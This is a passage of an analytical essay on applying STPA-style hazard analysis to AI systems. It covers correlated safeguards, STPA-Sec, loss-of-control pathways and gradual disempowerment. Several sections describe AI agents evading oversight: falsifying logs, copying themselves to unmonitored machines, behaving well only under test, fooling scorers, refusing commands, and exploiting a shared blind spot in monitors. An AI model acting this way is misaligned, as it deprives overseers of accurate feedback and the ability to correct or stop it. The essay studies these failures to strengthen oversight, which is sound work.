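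### Can a language model do the analysis?

If time is the main obstacle, a language model might remove it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

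This design stops the model from skipping a type of unsafe control action. But the model can still leave a controller, such as the maker of the US healthcare algorithm, out of the control structure, in which case the program creates no entries for that controller.

The researchers used five models, all released in 2024 or 2025, to analyze an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, but repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar numbers. A company that tested only one model could therefore see similar results each time and wrongly conclude that the analysis was complete.

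In a further step, called "meta-STPA", the tool analyses AI-assisted safety tools, including itself. The researchers used this analysis to derive eight rules for running such a tool, including logging every call to the model and treating the system description as untrusted input. When two stronger models analysed the tool, their combined results covered all eight rules, compared with three for a weaker pair.

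The main check on these results was a program that searched the text for keywords. The weaker pair's analysis matched six of the eight topics with no rules in its instructions, but only three with the full set. Longer system descriptions also tended to produce more matches. The researchers conclude that the count partly reflects how much text a model writes. When they had another language model judge the same analyses, its agreement with the keyword program was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

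In a separate test, the researchers gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing invented standards. A list of 21 rules for writing a good analysis raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. This shows that a model can follow instructions for writing an analysis. No safety engineers independently assessed the results, so it is unclear whether the hazards are real or whether the model found the important ones. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the tool as an aid to expert review.

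### Should an analysis include probabilities?

Leveson distrusts accident probabilities, especially for software. Her objection is stronger for AI in one respect, because nobody has records of the catastrophes that worry people most. A researcher interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said of some social harms that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

Advocates of quantitative risk modelling can reply that people have to set priorities anyway. A company cannot fix every problem at once, and a regulator cannot enforce a limit on risk without a way to measure it. An organisation that refuses to estimate likelihood still ranks its hazards, and that ranking may rely on a worse estimate that nobody examines.

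Klein says that his team at Google Maps ranks loss scenarios by the number of ways each can occur, then considers the cost of preventing them. Snover adds that the MIT approach, which tries to solve every problem, suits nuclear plants but not commercial software. But the number of ways an accident can happen is a poor substitute for its likelihood. Suppose one accident can happen in ten ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, and another can happen in only one way, with a 1 in 100 chance per year. The count ranks the first accident higher, although the second is about ten times as likely.

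FMEA's scores can also be misleading. Analysts rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the ratings. The method would give equal priority to a deadly but rare failure scored 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 and a trivial but common one scored 2 × 10 × 5 = 100.

The two sides could agree to measure the parts of a system that people can test repeatedly. Suppose an automatic monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful code changes and a human reviewer misses 1 in 10. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 1,000 harmful changes gets past both. But if both miss changes for the same reason, such as a convincing explanation, as many as 1 in 100 could get through. STPA can reveal that shared weakness, and an experiment can then measure how often both miss the same change.

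Hazard analysis can therefore supply the scenarios for a numerical model. The model's total risk estimate will leave out any scenario the analysts did not think of, so it will tend to be too low. Leveson's objection applies most strongly to this estimate, because a manager may remember the number and forget what it omits.

### From hazard analysis to a safety case

A safety case has to connect a broad claim, such as "this agent will not leak confidential data", to specific evidence. STPA provides much of that connection, because analysts derive safety constraints from each hazard and identify scenarios in which those constraints could fail. The table applies this to Mylius's example of a security team that lets a leaking agent keep running.

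| What STPA identifies | Claim in the safety case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint: the team must stop the agent before data leave the company | The team can act in time | Timed drills, and tests of how quickly the agent can send data |
| Loss scenario: research leaders resist the shutdown | They cannot overrule the team | Written authority, and a drill held just before a deadline |
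| Loss scenario: the team wrongly trusts closer monitoring to keep the data in | Staff know what monitoring can miss | Tests of the monitoring, and a check that the team has seen the results |

The rules for Tetteh and colleagues' tool would help here because they require every safety constraint to name a responsible controller, include a testable condition, and suggest a way to verify it.

The hardest claim to support is that the analysts found every important scenario. Analysts agree only weakly with one another, so one team's list is not enough evidence. A second team could repeat the analysis independently, and the company could publish how much the two lists overlap. The company would also need to update the safety case when it changes the model or its use, since an analysis may not hold in a new setting.

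Kroll and colleagues feared that people would treat a finished analysis as proof of safety, and supporters of STPA can encourage this by how they describe it. In their slides, Klein and colleagues promise a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". *STPA for Program Management* uses the phrase "not exhaustive", which would be more accurate in a safety case.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool is meant to prevent overconfidence by rejecting phrases such as "certification-ready". It also blocks PDF export until the analysis passes its automatic checks or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. But those checks mostly cover how the analysis is written and organised. A polished report that passes them could still omit a hazard, and readers could trust it more than a rough draft with the same omission.

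### Who uses these methods in AI?

Google is the clearest public example of a major AI company using these methods, although it mostly describes applying them to conventional software. Google says it is "exploring" STAMP and uses STPA and CAST. Falzone and Sloss mention work on Google's cloud systems, internal networks and several products. Klein and Barroso, in *STPA for Software Workshop*, offer training to engineers from other organisations. None of these accounts describes an analysis of Gemini, Google's frontier model.

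Published uses of STPA on AI, such as Rismani and colleagues' case studies and the two studies of frontier AI companies, come mainly from researchers. Developers may be using STPA privately, but outsiders cannot learn from unpublished analyses.

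## Does hazard analysis still work against an adversary?

Engineers developed hazard analysis for accidents, in which nobody is trying to cause the loss. An adversary either wants the loss or accepts it in pursuit of another goal. It might be a hacker, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that works against its operators.

An adversary searches for the scenario the analyst left out. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler set off the fatal software error only by chance, when she quickly corrected a typing mistake. Someone who knew about the error and wanted to harm patients could have set it off at every treatment.

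An adversary can also falsify feedback. At Tyler, the dose reading was wrong because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors, but an attacker can choose a wrong reading that suits the attack. The Stuxnet malware made a controller treat its centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, so the controller commanded a speed increase when they were already at their maximum, which damaged them.

Finally, an adversary can defeat several safeguards at once by finding a weakness they share.

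### Why three safeguards may not give one in a million

Suppose an AI agent could make a million different harmful changes to a company's software. An AI monitor, an AI code reviewer and a human reviewer check every change, and each misses 1 in 100 of the harmful ones. If their misses are unrelated, the monitor misses 10,000 changes, the AI reviewer misses 100 of those, and the human misses 1 of those 100. An accidental error that is equally likely to be any of the million therefore has a 1 in a million chance of getting past all three.

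But all three may trust a convincing explanation from the agent. If this accounts for 1,000 of the changes that each of them misses, those 1,000 get past all three. In the worst case, all three miss the same 10,000.

| How the misses overlap | Changes that all three miss | Chance that one accidental error gets through | Chance for an opponent who tries 1,000 changes at random | Chance for an opponent who knows the gap |
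|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | Certain |
| 1,000 in common | About 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Certain |
| All in common | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Certain |

Independent safeguards make the gap harder to find, but they give no protection once the opponent has found it. A fourth safeguard helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the other three. In the middle row, a fourth check whose misses were unrelated to the others' would reduce the 1,000 changes to about 10, whereas one that also relied on the agent's explanations would leave all 1,000.

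The 63% figure assumes that nobody reacts to failed attempts, although at least one safeguard catches each of them. If staff stop the agent after its first failed attempt, it gets only one try, and its chance of success falls to about 1 in 1,000. A strict rule for responding to alerts can reduce the risk as much as another layer of checking. When OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert in June 2026, the agents got more tries. But an opponent who can practise on a copy of the safeguards may fail many times without setting off an alert.

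### Does intent matter?

Supporters of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can reply that their method already allows for adversaries. It defines a hazard by what happens under worst-case environmental conditions, and the analyst doesn't need to know what caused those conditions.

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System* (2022), which compares three ways to assess the risks to a ship, gives an example that supports this reply. An intruder, a poorly trained crew member or a service engineer could damage the engine by entering wrong settings. A check that rejects settings beyond a safe limit would stop all three, whatever their reasons.

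The reply is strongest when the design makes a dangerous action impossible. The Therac-20's protective circuits would have stopped a saboteur at the keyboard just as they stopped the students in Chicago, but not one who opened the machine and disconnected the circuits. An analyst who thinks only about accidents has little reason to ask who can reach a safeguard and disable it.

Assuming the worst keeps a hazard on the list, but it does not reveal every way the worst could happen. Analysts still have to think of the loss scenarios, and a determined opponent may think of some they missed.

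### STPA for security

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) applied hazard analysis to security in a method called STPA-Sec. They wanted security specialists to focus less on threats as the immediate cause of a loss and more on the structure that let the system become vulnerable. A company can redesign its own system, but it has little influence over who attacks it and may know almost nothing about them.

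Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, describe the steps and apply them to the *Revolt*, a three-metre scale model of an autonomous ship:

1. The analysts choose the losses. For the *Revolt*, these included collision, fire, sinking, and loss of cargo or information.
2. They identify the hazards and the safety constraints.
3. They draw the control structure and the computer network, and look for unsafe control actions. For example, a command from shore to change speed might reach the boat too late.
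4. They look for causes, including deliberate ones. The command might be late because someone has jammed the Wi-Fi.

STPA-Sec has almost the same steps as ordinary STPA. The main difference is that its analysts consider deliberate causes, using prompts such as tampered feedback or a manipulated control program.

Young, a US Air Force officer, also developed a modified version called Functional Mission Analysis. According to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, the Air Force made it the standard method for its new Mission Defense Teams, and other parts of the Defense Department use it to protect missions from cyber disruption. Syracuse University, which hosted a workshop that Young led, describes STPA-Sec and Functional Mission Analysis as the foundation of the Air Force's mission analysis. Neither source shows that the method prevented attacks.

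Evidence from direct comparisons is limited. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that STPA combined with STPA-Sec could take longer than FMVEA, a security version of failure mode and effects analysis, but helped analysts identify more hazards.

### What STPA-Sec misses

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* and the CyberShip study both criticize STPA-Sec for overlooking attacks that steal information without disturbing the system. A control structure shows commands and feedback, but a thief can copy a file without changing either. On the *Revolt*, for instance, a malicious operator could install a program that records keystrokes and learn what cargo the boat carries without affecting its steering.

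Listing the loss does not fully solve this problem. Torkildson and colleagues listed loss of information among their losses, yet STPA-Sec alone missed several ways it could happen. They then added five security techniques in turn. The most useful, a data flow diagram, revealed five more threats, mostly from unencrypted connections. It shows where information enters, moves and is stored, including information that does not affect control. The other four techniques revealed two, one, one and no additional threats.

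Torkildson and colleagues also found more security needs when they drew the data flow diagram before looking for unsafe control actions. They recommend analysing security both before and after safety. But they compared the result with their own earlier analysis of the same boat, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also did not attack the boat to test which threats were real.

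Another criticism is that STPA-Sec has no model of the attacker. The CyberShip study used it to find 17 unsafe control actions. Several could occur if an intruder took over the engine controller, but the method did not identify how the intruder might get in. The study recommends combining it with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack:

- pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- denying having done something
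- disclosing information
- blocking a service
- gaining extra permissions

With this list, an analyst would ask whether an intruder could impersonate the engine controller and fill a ballast tank to the wrong level. But STRIDE is a security method that leaves out accidental safety risks, so the two lists complement each other. None of the three methods in the study accounted for how easy a weakness is to exploit or how skilled the attacker is. An analyst could therefore spend as much effort on an attack that needs years of expertise as on one a beginner could carry out.

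*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) also reports several limitations that its researchers found when they analysed a hybrid car's battery management system. Like most of the critics, they propose improving the method rather than abandoning it.

*STPA-Cyber* examines each feedback signal as well as each command, because attackers can target both. Ordinary STPA includes false feedback among the causes of an unsafe command, but an analyst who starts from commands may give it less attention. *Maritime Cybersecurity as a Contested Control System* adds interaction with an adversary. It reports that this revealed more feedback problems and false process models than conventional static approaches did, though the result comes from scenarios rather than attacks on working ships.

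The CyberShip study also shows why independent feedback is valuable. An intruder could make the bridge display the wrong route, but the study rates collision and rerouting as unlikely because the crew also look out of the window. Malware on the ship's computers can't change what they see there. The study rates a wrong water level in the ballast tanks as more likely to go unnoticed for a while.

### When the adversary is an AI system

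Analysts who study hackers can draw on decades of recorded attacks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that risk modellers have used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, to divide cyber misuse into steps and estimate the probability of each. Loss of control over an AI system has no established equivalent. No such catastrophe has happened, so analysts can't estimate a rate from past cases, and tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature to use instead.

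The paper also applies the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not account for an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

Carlucci and colleagues note that none of their four patterns of weakening controls requires an adversarial agent, but the patterns could still help one. For example, staff may remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, so they might remove a rule that an agent had avoided triggering for several months. An analyst using FRAM would see the removal as a reasonable response to a rule that seemed useless, and would have no particular reason to ask whether the agent was avoiding it.

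The FRAM model also shows that an adversary could do the most damage by changing the company's policies, which affect the developer, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. An agent that could change those policies might weaken all of these safeguards at once.

Oliver Sourbut makes a broader argument in a 2026 essay on Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. He works at the Future of Life Foundation and previously modelled loss-of-control risk at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*. The essay closely follows his talk at Noeon Research's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*.

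Sourbut describes a simple control structure in which society oversees companies, company leaders oversee development and deployment, and the people doing that work control the agent. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent can in principle act on any level above it, because a user told it to or because it has a misaligned goal of its own. Analysts therefore have to treat the controllers as possible targets.

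In his account, a controller needs to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. Each of these is a possible point of attack:

- **Sensing:** an agent could falsify its logs, or copy itself to computers that the company does not monitor.
- **Understanding and deciding:** lobbying could distort a regulator's view of the risks or influence its decisions.
- **Acting:** the public could lose the economic or political power to restrain an AI system, even if people saw the danger.

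Sourbut expects loss of control to develop through a series of such breaches, each of which can make the next easier. For instance, falsified logs could mislead a company's leaders, who might then give a regulator false assurances. The regulator would then have less reason to investigate, giving the agent more time.

The essay gives analysts a useful way to look for weaknesses, but it does not estimate how likely any of this is. Some of its examples need no adversary. Sourbut worries that automating research would leave fewer people who might notice and report a problem, and a company could do this to save money. He also thinks AI could strengthen oversight, for example by helping investigators trace who or what took an action.

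People already corrupt the feedback their superiors receive, as two Australian officials did in the Robodebt scheme. The new danger is that one AI system, or many copies of it, might do this at several levels at once.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can undermine tests and monitoring. Models sometimes reason about whether they are being tested, and one of Anthropic's models wrongly concluded that a real target was part of a simulation. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developers will form a false process model of its behaviour in use.

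Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, and outside reviewers found a flaw that could have let agents hide from monitoring. The agents falsified the records to fool an automated scorer, not people, but a company still cannot safely rely on its own logs to show that its agents are behaving.

### Where adversarial testing is needed

The early steps of STPA still work well against an adversary. Leaked data is a loss whether a thief took it or an employee emailed it to the wrong person, and the safety constraint is the same. The control structure also shows which controllers and feedback channels an adversary might attack.

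The list of loss scenarios is much less reliable, so a company should have a red team (people or software that play the adversary) try to break the list's assumptions. The examples below are for a coding agent like the one Carlucci and colleagues studied.

| Assumption in the analysis | What the red team could try |
|---|---|
| The monitor and the reviewer miss different things | Find one harmful change that gets past both |
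| The logs show what the agent did | Alter the logs, then see whether staff notice by comparing them with a record the agent cannot reach |
| Staff will stop the agent after an alert | Send many false alarms before a real attack, and time the response |
| The agent behaves in use as it does in tests | Give it tasks that it cannot tell apart from ordinary work |

Hazard analysis makes red teaming more useful by directing it to the assumptions that matter most. The red team can then report gaps the analysts missed, and the analysts can look for the same weaknesses elsewhere in the system. For example, if a convincing explanation got one harmful change past a reviewer, the analysts would check every other safeguard that relies on the agent's explanations.

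A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows that this red team found no way through in the time it had, and a real opponent may have longer. A company that uses its own models as the red team, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in October, also has to consider whether the models might hold back. Even an honest and skilful red team can say little about a much faster or more knowledgeable opponent.

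## Can a control structure hold a system more capable than its controllers?

An AI system could be hard to control even while doing its best to help. In STAMP, a controller needs an adequate process model, timely feedback and commands that work. A system far more capable than its controllers could leave them with none of these.

Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid better than any engineer could. The engineers don't understand why it keeps one transmission line half empty, so their process model is poor. It makes thousands of adjustments before they can read about the first, so feedback reaches them too late. They order it to fill the line, which would cause the blackout that the spare capacity is there to prevent. If the system refuses, they cannot tell whether it is protecting the grid or has stopped taking orders.

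Barrett and colleagues list this kind of refusal as one way people could lose control. In their scenario, the AI shares its designers' objectives but understands the situation better than the controller, so it ignores a command that would create a hazard. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than us in every area. That problem would remain even if the AI were obedient.

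### The law of requisite variety

The best-known theoretical limit on controllers comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) calls it the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in or responses it can make.

A heater can illustrate the law. Suppose the weather cools a room by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 5, and the heater can add 0, 1 or 2. The table shows how far the room ends up from its target temperature.

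| Cooling | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 1 | Heater adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 | −3 |

The heater can keep the room on target in the first three rows. In the last three, the most consistent result it can achieve is a room 3 degrees too cold in each. No choice of settings can reduce these two outcomes to one, because no temperature appears twice in the same column.

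*Ashby Ch 11*, a guide to the relevant chapter, gives the general rule. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the controller is left with at least *r*/*c* outcomes, which here is 6/3 = 2. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

Variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

*The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response from the controller. If better insulation kept the room from ever cooling by more than 2 degrees, three heater settings would be enough.

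*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do. A powerful heater is no use in a blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full power. Timing also matters, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room comfortable. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test in June 2026 but did not.

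People who doubt that humans can control superhuman AI sometimes cite Ashby's law, which supports them if every new thing the AI can do calls for a different response. But a working off switch produces the same outcome whatever the AI was doing, so one response can deal with any number of disturbances. The law therefore does not show that overseers must match the AI's whole range of abilities. They need a switch that works, time to use it before the harm is done, and a way to manage without the system afterwards, which the grid's engineers might lack.

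Buffering also helps the overseers, because an AI that can reach only a few systems can disturb only those, however clever it is. According to a summary of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby himself discussed very large systems, which people have to regulate without ever knowing them completely.

The law also applies only to the number of different outcomes, not to how bad they are. The heater's most consistent policy leaves the room 3 degrees too cold when the weather cools it by 3 or 4 degrees, even though the heater could have brought the room closer to the target in both cases.

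### Does a controller need a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves less than its title suggests. It seems to offer a stronger argument, that if a controller has to model whatever it controls, and people cannot model a superhuman AI, then they cannot control it.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes less varied by choosing one of those responses more often, so it is not the best possible regulator. The best possible regulator's responses to any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them.

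The simplest optimal regulator is then a fixed rule that gives one response for each state, such as "if the room cools by 2 degrees, add 2 degrees". Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system. But it can give the same response for every state, so an off switch would count as a model of any machine it could stop, even though it contains no information about the machine.

Low entropy is also different from safety, since a radiation machine that killed every patient would have perfectly consistent outcomes. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2021) develops a version of the theorem that uses a less "silly" notion of a model, replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, and allows for imperfect knowledge. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that the original paper makes misleading claims and never clearly states what it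 shows.

Neither result settles whether people could control a superhuman AI. Conant and Ashby do say that regulating something that changes over time requires a model that changes with it. This applies directly to present AI systems, because staff who have learned how a system behaves may have to learn again after each update.

### One control loop, examined part by part

Barrett and colleagues take a more practical approach. They start with a single control loop in which people control a process that includes an AI system, then ask how the AI could contribute to a failure in each part of the loop while the system is in use.

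| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | Regulators have set no safety constraints, or only vague ones; staff depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax a rule because nothing has gone wrong; they decide more slowly than the AI acts |
| The controller's process model | Staff are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities; the AI behaves well only while they are testing it; conditions change and nobody notices |
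| The controlled process | The AI ignores some commands because it has other goals, ranks its goals differently, or understands the situation better |
| Feedback and the delivery of commands | Feedback is late, missing or false; the AI rejects a command by claiming that the real controller is an impostor |

Few of these causes require superhuman ability. A hospital could come to depend on a mediocre scheduling program, and a ministry could relax a rule after a few years without an incident. Chin and colleagues also conclude that people can lose control to AI "far below the level of superintelligence". The causes that worsen as the AI becomes more capable are mainly the gaps in speed and knowledge, its ability to deceive, and the controllers' tendency to underestimate it.

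To test their table, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag planned bombings. Overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with tips from other sources. In one scenario, the overseers add a keyword to the agent's instructions, which changes how it interprets every conversation and makes it less accurate overall. The analysis is useful, but the agent does work that a human intelligence officer would once have done.

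They leave out several features that a superhuman system would probably have. Their loop contains no group of AI agents working together, no AI that modifies itself, and no controller that uses AI to help with oversight. They also leave out the managers and regulators above the controller, except to note that these may fail to provide good safety constraints. They accept that whether the method works on AI at or above human level is an open question, for which there can be no evidence yet.

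### Is a chief executive a good comparison?

Barrett and colleagues give one reason for hope, which is that analysts have already applied STPA to organisations where, in a sense, a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one. A chief executive controls thousands of people who together can do far more than the executive could alone.

The comparison works because the company consists of people much like its chief executive. The executive can ask an engineer to explain a decision and pay a second engineer to check the explanation. Staff work at roughly the same speed as the executive and need their wages. If some of them commit fraud, others may report it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that uses rules and bonuses to align its drivers' goals with its own, rather than directing their every move.

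An organisation made up of copies of one AI model might have none of this. The copies could share a blind spot, so a second opinion would add little, and a bonus might not motivate them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it pursues an objective, and how widely it could deceive.

In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses the comparison to argue for pessimism. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. The executive's eight-hour day would last 400 hours at the company, or ten working weeks. By the time the executive had read the morning's reports, staff would have made weeks of further decisions.

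Real executives, who live at the same speed as their staff, sometimes fail to control them too. At least two Australian officials misled people above or outside their departments about Robodebt. The comparison is more useful as a list of conditions for control than as evidence that control will last. An AI company could try to recreate some of those conditions by having unrelated models check one another and by slowing its system down until people could follow the work, though slowing it down would remove much of its value.

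### Hazard analysis of imagined machines

Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with one another, have already analysed the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, used a hypothetical AGI devised by the physicist Max Tegmark to consider what their field could contribute.

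*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) analysed an imagined combat aircraft with an AGI and no crew. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied the aircraft more fully, using two methods related in spirit to STPA. In Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes, analysts map a system's purposes, functions and equipment, then consider what would happen if each one failed. In Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links, they do the same for the connections between tasks, between people or machines, and between pieces of information.

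Salmon and colleagues found five main categories of risk in the aircraft system:

- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment
- superintelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, which usually means that people lose abilities by depending on machines

The list covers more than the usual worry that a machine will turn on its makers. A machine could also enfeeble people by working well, as Bainbridge's account of fading skills would suggest.

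*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2024) applied the same forward-looking approach to a future AGI that manages road transport. Unlike the aircraft, this AGI would have a peaceful purpose, and people would encounter it every day.

These studies show that analysts can produce a structured list of risks for a machine that nobody has built. But they cannot confirm that the list is right, because the machine has no records, operators or accidents to check it against. The researchers also have to decide before they start what the AGI can do, so the results will leave out any ability they fail to imagine.

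### Control inversion

Aguirre argues that people could not control a superintelligence at all, at least if companies continue on their present course. In his view, meaningful control requires people to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Understanding the system depends on a good process model and feedback, and the other four requirements are commands.

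He gives three reasons why people would not keep this control. First, control puts people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are, which overlaps with the problem of deliberate evasion. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for human control to be meaningful. Third, companies are racing one another and have strong economic reasons to hand over decisions, so they will weaken whatever controls exist. He concludes that such systems would absorb power instead of granting it, and that the winner of the race would not control its creation for long, if at all.

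The second reason is the most troubling for system safety because it remains even if the AI has good intentions. The grid's engineers might end up approving every recommendation because they had no basis for rejecting one. The AI would then be making the decisions, even though the engineers were still part of the control structure.

Aguirre's argument is weaker against a system with narrow powers. For example, if a superhuman program could only propose mathematical proofs, people could check them with a simpler program. Aguirre accepts that companies might in theory reach controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, which come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour, if they expanded capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require them to reverse almost all their current priorities. Hazard analysis can also examine the races and delegation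 in his third reason now, because both arise among people, including managers, investors and government officials.

### Learning without a second chance

System safety engineers have learned much of what they know by investigating accidents. After the deaths in Tyler, AECL added independent interlocks, and after the crash in Tempe, Uber changed its software. No one could make such corrections after a catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ended human control. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the point where we failed" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*).

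Conant and Ashby distinguish error-controlled from cause-controlled regulation. When a cow's blood cools, its brain responds by generating heat. This is error-controlled regulation, because the blood has to cool first. The cow also senses cold air on its skin and can warm itself before its blood cools at all. This is cause-controlled regulation, the only one of the two that can in principle prevent every deviation.

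Accident investigation is error-controlled. Hazard analysis is meant to be cause-controlled, so the objection is less damaging to it, but still applies because analysts learn which causes to look for largely from earlier accidents. Before it happened, few people would have thought to ask whether a huge overdose could produce a low dose reading.

Smaller incidents can reveal weaknesses in a control structure before a catastrophe does. The 2026 break-ins exposed weak isolation and slow responses, and the companies survived them. Barrett and colleagues also recommend regular audits, which can find weaknesses before an event exposes them all at once. But this works only if a more dangerous system would fail in the same ways as present ones. A more capable agent might make fewer visible mistakes, so staff could see fewer incidents while the danger rose.

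A clean record is also poor evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of 30 years without one. If the catastrophe left no survivors, anyone able to check the record would find it clean, whatever the risk had been. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may take a clean record as proof that their precautions were unnecessary.

### Could the analysis show that a system should not be built?

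Some people think that a superintelligence may be uncontrollable. Barrett and colleagues reply that modelling its control structure could help designers see that they could not control it and therefore should not build it.

An analyst would ask who could enforce each safety constraint, using what feedback and commands. For the power grid, one constraint might be that engineers can take over from the AI without causing a blackout. If nobody can still run the grid by hand and no simpler program can replace the AI, no controller can enforce that constraint. The operator could then train engineers, limit the AI to giving advice, or decide not to install it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* contains a similar rule that a company must detect when a model outgrows its safeguards and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover.

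The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that the framework is not meant for deciding whether companies should train or deploy more capable systems. A diagram can also mislead, because an analyst can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" whether or not the command would work. And a company can always say it will find the missing control later.

The analysis would have more influence if a regulator required the company, before building the system, to show that each constraint was enforceable. Otherwise the company might accept the finding but build the system anyway, for fear that a rival would do so first.

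### Losing influence gradually

The danger discussed so far comes from one very capable system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plot by AI systems to seize power.

The argument starts with why economies and states serve people even moderately well. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. Wages have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. People can buy things mainly because others will pay for their work.

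If AI did most of the work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Workers would have less reason to learn skills that a machine might soon replace, making replacement more likely. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have little reason to represent citizens whose work it no longer needed. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

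This is the kind of drift Rasmussen described, spread across a whole society. Each employer makes a sensible decision to save money, and no single decision removes people from control. A strike, for instance, is a command that works only if the employer needs the strikers. Workers could keep the legal right to strike long after strikes had stopped having any effect, so a diagram of the control structure would look unchanged.

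Kasirzadeh likewise contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms, which researchers usually classify as ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which disruptions weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, people lose their jobs to AI and eventually cannot afford basic needs. Governments would therefore provide much of the remedy by managing AI's spread and making sure that people's needs are met.

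*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because workers without wages stop buying things, and they can vote for restrictions on AI while their votes still count.

STAMP suits the gradual scenario better in some ways than the sudden one. The controllers are people and institutions whose behaviour analysts can study now, and early harms leave time to learn. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broad enough to cover the gradual scenario. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. But nobody is in charge of an economy the way a security team is in charge of an agent, and Barrett and colleagues leave the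 analysis of systems without a single controller to future work.

The usual feedback could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people stay comfortable and output grows quickly, while more and more of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. For a government, judging success by economic growth would be the same kind of mistake as measuring illness by cost, as the healthcare algorithm did. The share of income that people earn from work, or the share of important decisions they still make, would give an earlier warning. People would still need enough power to act on that warning, and their power would shrink the longer they waited.
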